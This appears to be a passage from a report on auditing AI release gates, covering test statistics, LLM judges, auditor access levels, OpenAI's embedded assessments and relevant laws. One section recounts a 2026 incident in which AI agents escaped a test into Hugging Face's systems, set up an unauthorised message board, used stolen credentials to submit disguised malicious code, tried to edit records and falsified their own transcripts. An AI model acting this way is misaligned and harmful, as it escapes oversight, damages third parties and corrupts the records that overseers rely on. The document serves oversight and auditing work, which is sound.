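about 95% of the time. With 500 questions and a score of 96%, this is about 2.4 percentage points. A second run at 94% would then be no reason to doubt the recorded 96%, even though it is below the 95% threshold. A second run at 93% would need an explanation. The real tolerance should usually be tighter, because the two runs use the same questions and a model tends to get the same ones right each time.

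The auditor could therefore reasonably conclude that the gate worked correctly but report that a score of 96% on this test is weak evidence that the version should pass.

If the grader is itself a model, a handful of known cases isn't enough to test it. An LLM judge may reject one dangerous answer and accept the next, so the auditor has to estimate its error rate from a sample. Suppose the judge rejects all of 59 answers that doctors have labelled seriously wrong. A judge that missed 5% of such answers would reject all 59 just under 5% of the time, so the real miss rate is probably below 5%. Even a rate just under 5% could be far too high for the chatbot. Running a poor judge more often doesn't help. The PCAOB says of audit evidence in general that more evidence of the same type can't compensate for poor quality.

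By July, a supplier may also have withdrawn the model that acted as judge in March, and then nobody can repeat the original grading. If the developer kept the chatbot's answers, doctors or another judge can grade them again. This tests whether the March scores were reasonable, but not whether the March judge produced them. The developer can keep the files for its own models until the audit is over, but the auditor may have to repeat a few tests on a supplier's model before the period ends, while the model is still available. Under the US standard, an auditor who tests a control partway through the period must then consider what further evidence they need for the remaining months.

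Finally, a gate may use a criterion that the auditor can't apply. Two competent auditors could disagree about whether a model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone making a weapon, so this criterion probably isn't suitable under ISAE 3000. The auditor could instead accept a narrower claim about procedure, for instance that a named panel received the full test results before the release and recorded its reasons. Readers would then learn that the panel followed the process, but not whether its decision was right.

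Hiring experts helps only partly. When a company's own specialist supplies evidence, the PCAOB requires auditors to assess the specialist's ability and ties to the company, and to evaluate the data, assumptions and methods. The auditor needs more persuasive evidence if the company can influence the specialist's judgement. The doctors the chatbot's developer pays to label answers would be in a similar position. These checks could expose a careless or biased doctor, but careful doctors may still disagree if nobody has defined "seriously wrong".

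### Running as written and keeping risk acceptable

A gate could pass all of these tests of operation and still release dangerous models. If the auditor recomputes all 12 decisions and finds no discrepancy, that is good evidence that the gate ran as written, but not that it keeps seriously wrong answers within 10 per 100,000 conversations. To support that second claim, each part of the gate has to meet a harder standard.

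| Part of the gate | If the gate ran as written | If the gate keeps risk acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The gate used the 95% in the policy | A version that scores 95% meets the criterion in use |
| Questions | The gate used the approved test set | The questions cover the situations in which serious errors happen |
| Grader | The approved judge graded every answer | The judge recognises seriously wrong answers |
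| Score | The recorded score matches the stored answers | The score predicts how often users get such answers |

The right-hand column is partly about what the PCAOB calls design. Design is easier for financial auditors to assess, because they can check a company's accounts against invoices and bank statements that already exist. But the chatbot's criterion concerns conversations that haven't happened at the time of release.

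An auditor can't infer that the gate works from the fact that no released version has hurt anyone. The PCAOB applies the same rule in accounting, where an auditor who finds no errors in the accounts must still test a control directly before concluding that it is effective. A chatbot without any reported incidents may have a good gate, careful engineers or users who don't report problems.

An auditor can test a gate directly by submitting a deliberately bad candidate. The auditor could take a released version, change its instructions so that it sometimes advises people to delay urgent treatment, and see whether the whole process stops it. This would test the questions and the grader as well as the final comparison, whereas a made-up score of 94% would test only the comparison. If the gate released the candidate, that would be strong evidence of a weakness, but holding it would be evidence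 only about that sort of fault. The auditor should also vary the faults, because a developer who knows what to expect can prepare for it. The PCAOB similarly asks auditors to make their tests somewhat unpredictable from year to year.

Repeating a test exactly can miss flaws in it, as Zhao shows with CatchBench, a benchmark Zhao helped create. CatchBench tests methods for spotting AI agents that have more permissions than their tasks require. A fresh run reproduced the published output exactly. One set of rules had an overall F1 score of 0.654, on a scale from 0 to 1 where both misses and false alarms lower the score. But flagging every agent scored 0.601, and did slightly better than the rules on two of the six data sources. On another source, a rule that looked only at the order of the entries scored a perfect 1.000 because of how the data had been put together. An auditor who only repeated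 the run would have found nothing wrong. For a safety test, the auditor should also ask for separate scores on each type of question and compare them with the scores of a trivial method, such as a judge that passes everything.

A single exception also affects the two kinds of conclusion differently. The version that skipped the gate on 9 April contradicts the claim that every version passed, but the gate may still count as effective, because the US standard allows a control some deviations. That tolerance makes sense for thousands of small payments, but it is much harder to defend for a release gate, because a single version that bypasses the gate might be dangerous.

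### An inventory of evidence for frontier laboratories

At a frontier laboratory, much of the evidence about a release is outside the gate's log. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists 13 kinds of evidence and suggests a test for each. The table gives the eight most relevant to a release decision. Internal auditors work for the company but report to its board, so they can usually see more than an outsider, although an external auditor could run the same tests if the company allowed it.

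| Evidence | Suggested test |
|---|---|
| Safety framework | Look for documented cases in which it stopped or substantially changed a decision |
| Unredacted board and risk committee minutes | Find out whether any deployment went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns |
| Statement of acceptable risk | Compare actual deployment decisions with its numerical limits |
| Saved copies of the model | Verify that the deployed version is the one that underwent safety evaluation |
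| Change history of code and settings | Look for unauthorised or undocumented changes |
| Full reports of adversarial testing | Check that fixes address the underlying cause and not just the prompts that worked |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Confirm that the evaluators tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities |
| Incident reports | Check that incidents led to changes in models, controls or policy |

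Comparing the evaluated model with the deployed one is probably the most useful check for the effort, since it takes little more than comparing two hashes and can expose a serious failure. The hashes should cover the whole release candidate, including the system prompt and safety filters. Meeting minutes could reveal problems that a gate's decision record can't, such as a director's objection that nobody followed up.

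An auditor may learn little from two of the tests. A company with no record of ever stopping a release may have an ineffective framework, or it may not have built a model that called for stopping. The comparison with numerical limits works only where such limits exist, and Stelling and colleagues seldom found them in the published frameworks. The inventory is illustrative, and Gomez and colleagues don't report trying it at a laboratory.

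An audit's findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, because people keep discovering new jailbreaks and better ways to prompt. Findings about logging and access controls last longer, and those about who has the authority to decide last longest. An auditor might therefore check once a year who can overrule the gate, but would have to check the LLM judge whenever its supplier updates it.

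Audits are usually too slow to keep up with model releases. Gomez and colleagues' sample audit plan allots 100 days to evaluating a model's ability to help with cyberattacks, and they cite a rate of roughly one major model release every 110 days. If the 100 days are one auditor's working days, the company could release its next model before the auditor had reported on the last. A team would finish sooner, but its report would still soon be out of date.

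### Keeping a gate's assurance current

In *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates*, Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) try to recompute the conclusion whenever something changes. Their gate uses bug reports from RepoAudit, a tool that relies on a language model, to decide whether a code change may join the main codebase. A second program, TAIP, works out whether the gate may still rely on RepoAudit, but doesn't judge the code change itself.

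TAIP arranges the claim as a tree. At the top is the claim that the tool is fit for this gate, below it are objectives and risks, and at the bottom are individual tests. A stored result counts only if its scope, configuration, origin, age and integrity match the current situation, much as in Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's six conditions. TAIP averages the accepted results for each test and combines them upwards with weights from the policy. It also gives each level a state:

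- "inconclusive" if required evidence is missing or doesn't match
- "fail" if a mandatory part fails or the score misses its threshold
- "pass with exceptions" if the whole passes but an optional part doesn't
- "pass" otherwise

Because the state is separate from the score, a high average can hide a failed optional test but not a failed mandatory one. The exception for a failed optional test stays attached to the final result, where an auditor can see it.

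To try this out, Lupo and colleagues ran RepoAudit 80 times on a small Python benchmark, 40 times with each of two OpenAI models. When they applied a stricter policy to the same evidence, the state changed from "pass with exceptions" to "fail". When they switched the tool from GPT-4o mini to GPT-4.1, TAIP withdrew the old evidence and returned "inconclusive". The health chatbot's gate could do the same when a supplier replaces its LLM judge. The policy would then determine whether "inconclusive" blocks the release or allows it with a recorded exception. An auditor should count those exceptions, because a gate that routinely makes them does little to block releases.

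After a policy change, TAIP took at most 1.1 milliseconds to produce a new state for one gate. For 1,000 simulated gates, the slowest update took 1.62 seconds, within the 5-second limit that Lupo and colleagues had set. These times exclude running RepoAudit and calling the language model, which are the slow and expensive parts. A developer using TAIP can therefore find out almost immediately that evidence is out of date, but getting new evidence takes as long as before.

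The experiment used one computer and copies of the same evidence, and it didn't measure whether RepoAudit finds bugs reliably. TAIP can't correct a wrong label in the benchmark. It reacts only to changes it can observe, so if a supplier replaced a model under the same name and no other recorded detail changed, TAIP would keep accepting the old evidence. A developer could reduce this risk by giving the judge the same doctor-labelled answers every day and treating an unusual shift in its verdicts as a change of model.

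An external auditor who wanted to rely on TAIP's states would also have to test TAIP, since it is another automated control with its own code, thresholds and list of people who can change them. The auditor would then have a dated history of whether the evidence was current at each release, and could concentrate on the releases that went ahead without current evidence.

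## What outside auditors are shown, and what the law requires

An auditor can recompute a gate's decision only if the developer shares the scores and the rules. Frontier developers have mostly been free to choose what they share. Brundage and colleagues point out that these developers usually grant access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessor may publish.

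### Four levels of access

Brundage and colleagues call the four steps of their scale AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level includes the access of the levels below it. In the table, an API is an interface that lets an outsider's software query the model, and a chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers.

| Level | Time | What the auditor can see | Records of release decisions |
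|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, chains of thought, an overview of the safeguards, the company's written statements | A little information about decisions on that system |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the workings of key systems, samples of training and testing logs, safety documents, past incidents, staff in several departments | Release checklists, escalation logs and decision records |
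| AAL-3, high | Several years | The full workings of every model, training data, internal messages about safety | Major decisions and safety exceptions, as the company makes them |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, for several independent teams, with tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | The same, with checks designed to expose deliberate deception |

An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This conclusion is about the model, but most of what the auditor knows about the company's decisions comes from the company's own statements.

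An AAL-2 auditor would rerun some of the company's evaluations, read the decision records and ask staff how they make decisions in practice. The auditor could then say, in the proposal's example, that it had "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". Finding out whether a company obeyed its own gate therefore requires at least AAL-2. Even at that level, the auditor may miss deliberate deception and problems in systems it didn't sample.

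Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. These sums are small for the largest laboratories, so money is probably not the main obstacle at the lower levels. Their January 2026 proposal described AAL-1 as already achievable and AAL-2 as achievable by the middle of the year, given agreed methods and better ways to protect trade secrets. It recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 depended on techniques that weren't ready, such as a reliable way to account for all of a company's computing power.

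The levels also differ in how much of the company they cover. A laboratory has many models, including research models, versions for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor could correctly find the flagship model well controlled while a riskier one runs inside the company, and a reader who took that finding as a verdict on the whole company would be misled. AAL-1 offers little protection against this mistake because the company and the auditor agree in advance on the one system to examine.

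Companies have good reasons to restrict auditors' access. A leaked file of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would let a thief run the model without its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on company premises or use monitored devices, as advisers do when they inspect a firm's secrets before a merger. They also say that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against the company.

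Secrecy can also protect the auditor, because a developer that sees the auditor's questions can train its next model to answer them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts. Hiding the prompts makes the test score more trustworthy, but it doesn't give the evaluator any of Google's release records.

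### A routine outside evaluation

Some existing evaluations look much like AAL-1. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI gave METR API access to the final model and a "railfree" version, along with raw chains of thought, a technical guide and updated answers to a risk questionnaire.

Nothing on that list is a record of how OpenAI decided to release the model. With this access, METR could test the model's abilities, but it couldn't check whether the people who approved the release had seen the results or overruled anyone.

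METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published text. METR states this at the top of the page, which is good practice, but readers still can't tell what the text would have contained without the approval requirement.

### Reading the records of the Hugging Face incident

The inquiry into the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems, went much further. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, and most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally. OpenAI then let outsiders examine what the models had done.

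METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes in unusual detail how its investigators worked. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. The company had planned a single two-day visit at the end of July, but invited them back twice in August after they raised questions about gaps in the data. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

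The investigators had two main sources. The first was a copy of a message board that the AI agents had set up without permission. It contained over 70,000 messages and files. The second was about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

Nobody could have read all the transcripts in six days. If they averaged 2 million tokens, or roughly 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 130,000 hours, or 65 years of full-time work. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which searched for patterns and picked out passages for people to inspect.

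These agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to understand. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent-looking description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

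GPT-5.6 Sol was also an awkward choice of reader because about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of it. METR says it did not catch the model lying in its analysis, but is not confident that it would have noticed. An auditor who has to use AI to read a laboratory's records would do better to use another supplier's model, or at least have two different models read the same sample. The laboratory might object to sending its transcripts to a competitor, so the auditor may need a model that can run on the laboratory's own computers.

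The inquiry did include a good test of whether its transcripts were complete. The investigators drew a random sample of 100 messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. But most transcripts had small gaps, so they thought they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. An auditor can use the same method on a release log by picking test results at random and tracing each one back to the run that produced it.

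The integrity of the records was harder to establish. By 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents had gained administrator access to a cluster running the software that held the message board. OpenAI copied the board the next day. The investigators saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never saw one succeed. They thought it unlikely that the copy was materially altered, though they couldn't rule it out. They also found small, obvious experiments in which agents falsified parts of their own transcripts, and noted that a sufficiently successful falsification might leave no evidence.

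OpenAI's influence over the inquiry took several forms:

- **Questions.** The two sides agreed on seven, one of which OpenAI had added. They left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and its plans for putting things right.
- **Data.** The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They asked for datasets, and OpenAI supplied them. For the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion.
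- **The model.** They couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.
- **Publication.** OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the private version of the report had more than 100.

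METR judges that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report says so. METR also admits that some of its drafting and redaction decisions were affected by knowing that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It stands by its findings, but an auditor with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about how companies might react.

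The Decoder reports that for a fuller investigation of this kind, METR wants to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. In July and August, it could interview staff and read most of the transcripts.

A release log is much smaller than this, and an auditor can read a hundred decision records in a few days without help from AI. The evidence behind those records is harder to check, because a safety evaluation of an AI agent can produce transcripts as long as those from the July incident. An auditor can check by hand that a panel saw a score of 96%, but may have to rely on AI, or on a small sample, to check that the score was right.

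### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with access like that of its own employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same for his company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, describes agreements covering four organisations. Embedded assessors work inside the company for a time.

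| Assessor | Subject | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data, test results, records of interventions in training, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts from training and testing, monitoring records |
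| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests, many earlier transcripts, safety documents |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Internal models and systems |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it try tasks and rewarding good results. Alignment means a model does what its developers intend.

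The arrangements vary in length, scope and audience. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce will have six weeks, starting in early December. METR can set its own priorities, but only within the one training run. A second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring still depends on agreement about its scope. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which makes its work look more like consultancy than audit, though it also plans to publish what it learns.

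Much of this access goes beyond AAL-1. Training data and the logs of training runs, for example, first appear at AAL-2. But none of the four descriptions includes release checklists or decision records, the part of AAL-2 that matters most for a release gate. The closest is a plan for Transluce to return for about eight weeks in early 2027. The newsletter thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that this assessment would include information on how evaluation results inform release decisions. If the two sides settle the details, it would be the first of these assessments to cover the release gate itself.

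*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce, sets out the most specific terms on publication. Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI sees the report first and can ask for the removal of trade secrets and other non-public information. Transluce can tell the public if these removals seriously affected its conclusions. It will also list the access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and what difference the refusals made. Disputes can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive the unredacted report.

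A more serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will examine at least one. The research model behind most of the July incident was also internal. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another internal model, the board committee would learn of it, but the public wouldn't learn of it from Transluce's report.

Apollo's terms, as thezvi quotes them, let OpenAI remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. A separate rule covers what employees say. If an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that a monitoring system was off for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

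The attestation rule has a sensible purpose, because an employee may be mistaken or may know only some of the facts. But it also gives the company a say over the evidence most likely to embarrass it. A financial auditor wouldn't publish one employee's remark either, but would look for the document that proved or disproved it. Apollo can do the same only where its access includes that document.

### Objections and OpenAI's answers

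Many researchers said that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

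Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, says that OpenAI often approves the individual assessors and chooses which staff they can speak to. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. thezvi argues that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Mikita Balesni, formerly of OpenAI, recalls outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, and recalls asking colleagues why auditors had to negotiate after Altman's public commitment.

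OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It says assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list, and can ask the company for statements about things they have learned informally. It says it aims to balance deep access with security, confidentiality and the independence of the assessments. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors would get some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

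The limits matter more for some questions than others. Apollo wants to know whether training rewarded models for subverting their instructions, and training data and transcripts are probably more useful for that than staff messages. Staff messages are probably more useful for examining a release decision, because a manager's request to finish a safety test by Friday, or an engineer's doubt about the result, is much more likely to be on Slack than in a decision record. An assessor who sees only official documents and meets only company-approved staff would have little chance of finding either.

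The length of the projects is another weakness. Assessors can't tell from a six-week visit whether a company follows its procedures when a launch is late. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published two months before the agreements, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months. Its minimum list covers monitoring of AI agents inside the company, their security controls and permissions, and model alignment. OpenAI's projects overlap with much of that list. The list doesn't include release decisions, so a company could meet GovAI's minimum without having them assessed.

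### What laws and voluntary codes reach

A law could give auditors access that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. The main measures differ in what they require a company to disclose and to whom.

| Measure | What the company provides | Who receives it | How far it reaches release decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework, and a summary of its risk assessments for each new frontier model | The public | A general account of the process and a summary of the results |
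| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety protocols and reports of serious incidents | The public and the state | Mainly the published protocols |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2028 | An independent compliance audit | The auditor, with a summary for the public | Depends on what the auditor tests |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, voluntary | A report on each of the most capable models, with the reasons for going ahead | The EU's AI Office | Directly, but in the company's own words |
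| White House accord of September 2026, voluntary | Independent assessments of safety controls | Depends on the arrangement | Only if the assessors examine the gate |

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that explains how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. The company may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what it publishes, but it must keep the unredacted information for five years, so an investigator could ask for it later. The law doesn't require an independent audit or the publication of the decision record for any particular model.

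Illinois goes further with SB 315, which MINT Research reports Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. From 2028, the law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. AVERI, the auditing institute that Miles Brundage runs, endorsed the bill.

A compliance audit is only as demanding as the rules it checks. If a framework says that the company "may consider" pausing, an auditor can hardly find that the company broke it by carrying on. The frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored contained many such phrases. A company could therefore make its audit easier by writing a vaguer framework, unless the law or the auditor requires more definite rules. An auditor could check a firm rule, such as "no release until the safety panel has recorded its reasons", against the decision records.

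The EU code covers release decisions most directly. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to explain to the AI Office why they consider a model's risks acceptable and how they decided to go ahead, including whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. This is close to what an auditor would want from a decision record. But the company writes the explanation, so a regulator would still need the underlying records to check its accuracy. The operating logs that Article 12 of the AI Act requires wouldn't be enough for that check.

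The White House accord, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is the loosest of the five. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents its November agreements as support for its commitments under the accord. A release gate is what auditors call an internal control, so an assessment under the accord could include one. The November agreements show that a company can claim to support the accord without letting the assessors examine its release gate.

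### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI in the same week as the agreements. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", and accused the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability. The state would have to prove these allegations in court.

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records that it could withhold from an invited assessor. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a judge can order a party to produce them. California could therefore ask OpenAI for internal messages about particular decisions, including the kind of Slack conversations that the November agreements leave out. OpenAI could argue that a request was too broad or that lawyers' advice was privileged, and the judge might keep trade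 secrets from the public.

The state can't obtain records that were never made or no longer exist. If staff approved a model in conversation and nobody wrote down the reasons, a court order can still compel them to testify about what they remember.

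## How often a gate passes the wrong model

An auditor with full access to the records may find that a gate followed its rules exactly and still released a model it should have held. A gate's false clearance rate is the share of candidates it releases among those that don't meet the risk criterion, and its false block rate is the share it holds among those that do.

A pass tells an auditor little unless they know how often the gate releases acceptable candidates and how often it releases unacceptable ones. A release log may contain neither rate, even if it records a hundred passes. Suppose a gate releases 5% of unacceptable candidates. If it releases 60% of acceptable ones, a pass multiplies the odds that a candidate is acceptable by 12. If it releases only 5% of acceptable ones, a pass is no evidence that a candidate is acceptable, because both kinds get through equally often.

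### Counting rare failures

Suppose the health chatbot's developer tests a new version on 20,000 conversations, a random sample of what real users ask, and doctors find no seriously wrong answers. The observed rate is zero, but a version with a true rate of 15 per 100,000 would also get a clean result in about 5% of such tests. The 95% upper bound is therefore 15 per 100,000. After n conversations without a failure, the bound is

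1 − 0.05^(1/n),

or roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three, and *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) mentions its use in emergency medicine for events too rare to appear in a sample.

The criterion allows only 10 per 100,000, so the test hasn't shown that the version meets it. To bring the bound down to 10, the developer needs

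n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 30,000

conversations without a failure. If the doctors find one failure, the same bound takes about 47,000 conversations. The table gives the chance that versions with different true rates would pass each test.

| Failures allowed | Conversations needed | True rate just over 10 per 100,000 | True rate 5 | True rate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
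| 1 | 47,000 | 5% | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 5% | 39% | 97% |

The zero-failure test strictly limits false clearance, but it wrongly blocks a version with half the permitted error rate 78% of the time. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the same result, a 22% pass rate, for a tolerance of 1% and a true error rate of 0.5%.

Longer tests that allow a failure or two block fewer good versions, but the developer has to choose the test length and the number of failures allowed before testing starts. If the developer plans for 30,000 conversations but extends the test to 47,000 whenever there is one failure, a version just over the limit has nearly an 8% chance of passing instead of 5%. The extension, like a repeated attempt, gives the version another chance to pass by luck.

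These figures assume that the sample resembles future conversations, that the version behaves the same way in a test as it does with users, and that the doctors catch every seriously wrong answer. If the doctors miss one in five, a clean result must cover about 37,500 conversations instead of 30,000.

The meaning of a clean result in a test for dangerous abilities also depends on how many attempts the model will get in use. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI agent that must complete four steps to do something dangerous. The testers start it at each step ten times, and it fails every time. They want to be 97.5% confident that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task.

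This record supports the claim for at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Each try at a single step counts as one attempt. An evidence record of "0 successes in 40 runs" therefore also needs to include how many attempts the developer expects in use and how much progress the agent loses when it fails. The calculation assumes that the agent is never more likely to succeed at a step in use than it was in the test, and the test can't check this assumption.

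### A gate whose errors someone counted

Measured error rates for release gates are rare. İşcan (2026), in *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning*, measured one for a gate that releases engineering plans rather than AI models. In this system, a small language model reads a written requirement and proposes which sensor reading a machine should use and whether to treat it as positive or negative. A separate rule-based program releases the plan only if both choices follow from the text or from a user's answer to one question.

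İşcan fixed a limit of 5% wrong releases before anyone wrote the test tasks. The gate then released 83 plans, all correct, which gives an upper bound of 3.54% on the rate of wrong releases. Later, outside that benchmark, it released one wrong plan in 146. This shows that the gate can release a wrong plan, but it is consistent with the earlier bound, since a rate of 3.54% would have produced about five.

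The 83 releases also came from a test in which the simulated user always answered correctly. When İşcan supplied wrong answers, the gate released the resulting plan in 169 of 431 cases. İşcan did not measure the gate's false block rate, which is how often it held back plans that the text supported.

### Tests that err together

Most release gates combine several tests so that one can catch what another misses. This works well if the tests make their mistakes independently. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) calculates what happens when they don't.

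Pollanen's pool contains n₊ acceptable candidates and n₋ unacceptable ones. The gate releases a share σ of the acceptable candidates (1 minus the false block rate) and a share q of the unacceptable ones (the false clearance rate). The expected share of released candidates that are acceptable is then

Π = n₊σ / (n₊σ + n₋q).

The main example has 1,000 unacceptable candidates and 10 acceptable ones. An unacceptable candidate passes any one test 30% of the time, and an acceptable one passes 95% of the time. If the tests are independent and a candidate must pass all eight, an unacceptable candidate passes the gate with probability q = 0.3⁸, or about 0.007%, and an acceptable one with probability σ = 0.95⁸, or about 66%. On average, the gate releases 6.6 acceptable candidates and 0.07 unacceptable ones, so 99% of its releases are acceptable.

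To represent tests that err together, Pollanen gives candidate i a hidden score on each test j:

S_ij = √ρ θ_i + √(1 − ρ) ε_ij.

Here θ_i is a random number drawn once for the candidate and shared by all its tests, while ε_ij is drawn afresh for each test. Both follow the standard normal distribution. The candidate passes a test if its score exceeds a cutoff, which Pollanen sets separately for good and bad candidates to keep their pass rates at 95% and 30%. A bad candidate with a high θ_i has a flaw that is hard for the whole suite to detect. The latent correlation ρ controls how much θ_i affects the score. Pollanen finds q by calculating the chance of passing the whole suite for each value of θ_i and averaging over θ_i.

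The table gives the number of tests needed for 99% of releases to be acceptable, if a candidate must pass them all.

| Latent correlation ρ | Tests needed | Good candidates released |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 56% |
| 0.2 | 26 | 43% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.4 | 377 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% |

The numbers rise so quickly because the bad candidates that pass ten tests mostly have well-hidden flaws, which an eleventh similar test will probably miss too. Each extra test also rejects a few more good candidates. At a correlation of 0.5, fewer than one good candidate in ten gets through.

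If the tests are independent, the developer can avoid most of this loss by tolerating some failures. With 20 independent tests, requiring 15 passes reaches the target of 99% acceptable releases and keeps nearly every good candidate, while requiring all 20 keeps only 36% of them. If the tests have a correlation of 0.3, only 86% of releases are acceptable even when the developer requires all 20 passes. Pollanen adds that a rule such as "15 of 20" suits tests that are all imperfect measures of the same thing. A developer shouldn't use it to excuse a failed privacy test because the safety tests went well.

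### The 500 checkpoints

Pollanen then considers a team with 500 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. About 10 of them meet the criterion. The team uses 12 tests with the same pass rates as before, and assumes a correlation of 0.2 without measuring it. The table compares what the team expects with what happens if the true correlation is 0.4.

| Passes required | True correlation | Good releases | Bad releases | Share acceptable |
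|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 12 | 0.2 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 94% |
| 12 of 12 | 0.4 | 6.9 | 4.3 | 62% |
| 11 of 12 | 0.2 | 8.6 | 2.3 | 79% |
| 11 of 12 | 0.4 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 40% |

Even under the team's assumption, no gate with these 12 tests reaches 99%. If the correlation is 0.4, the strictest gate releases about ten times as many bad checkpoints as the team expected. The decision records would look the same in both cases, since each released checkpoint would have passed all 12 tests.

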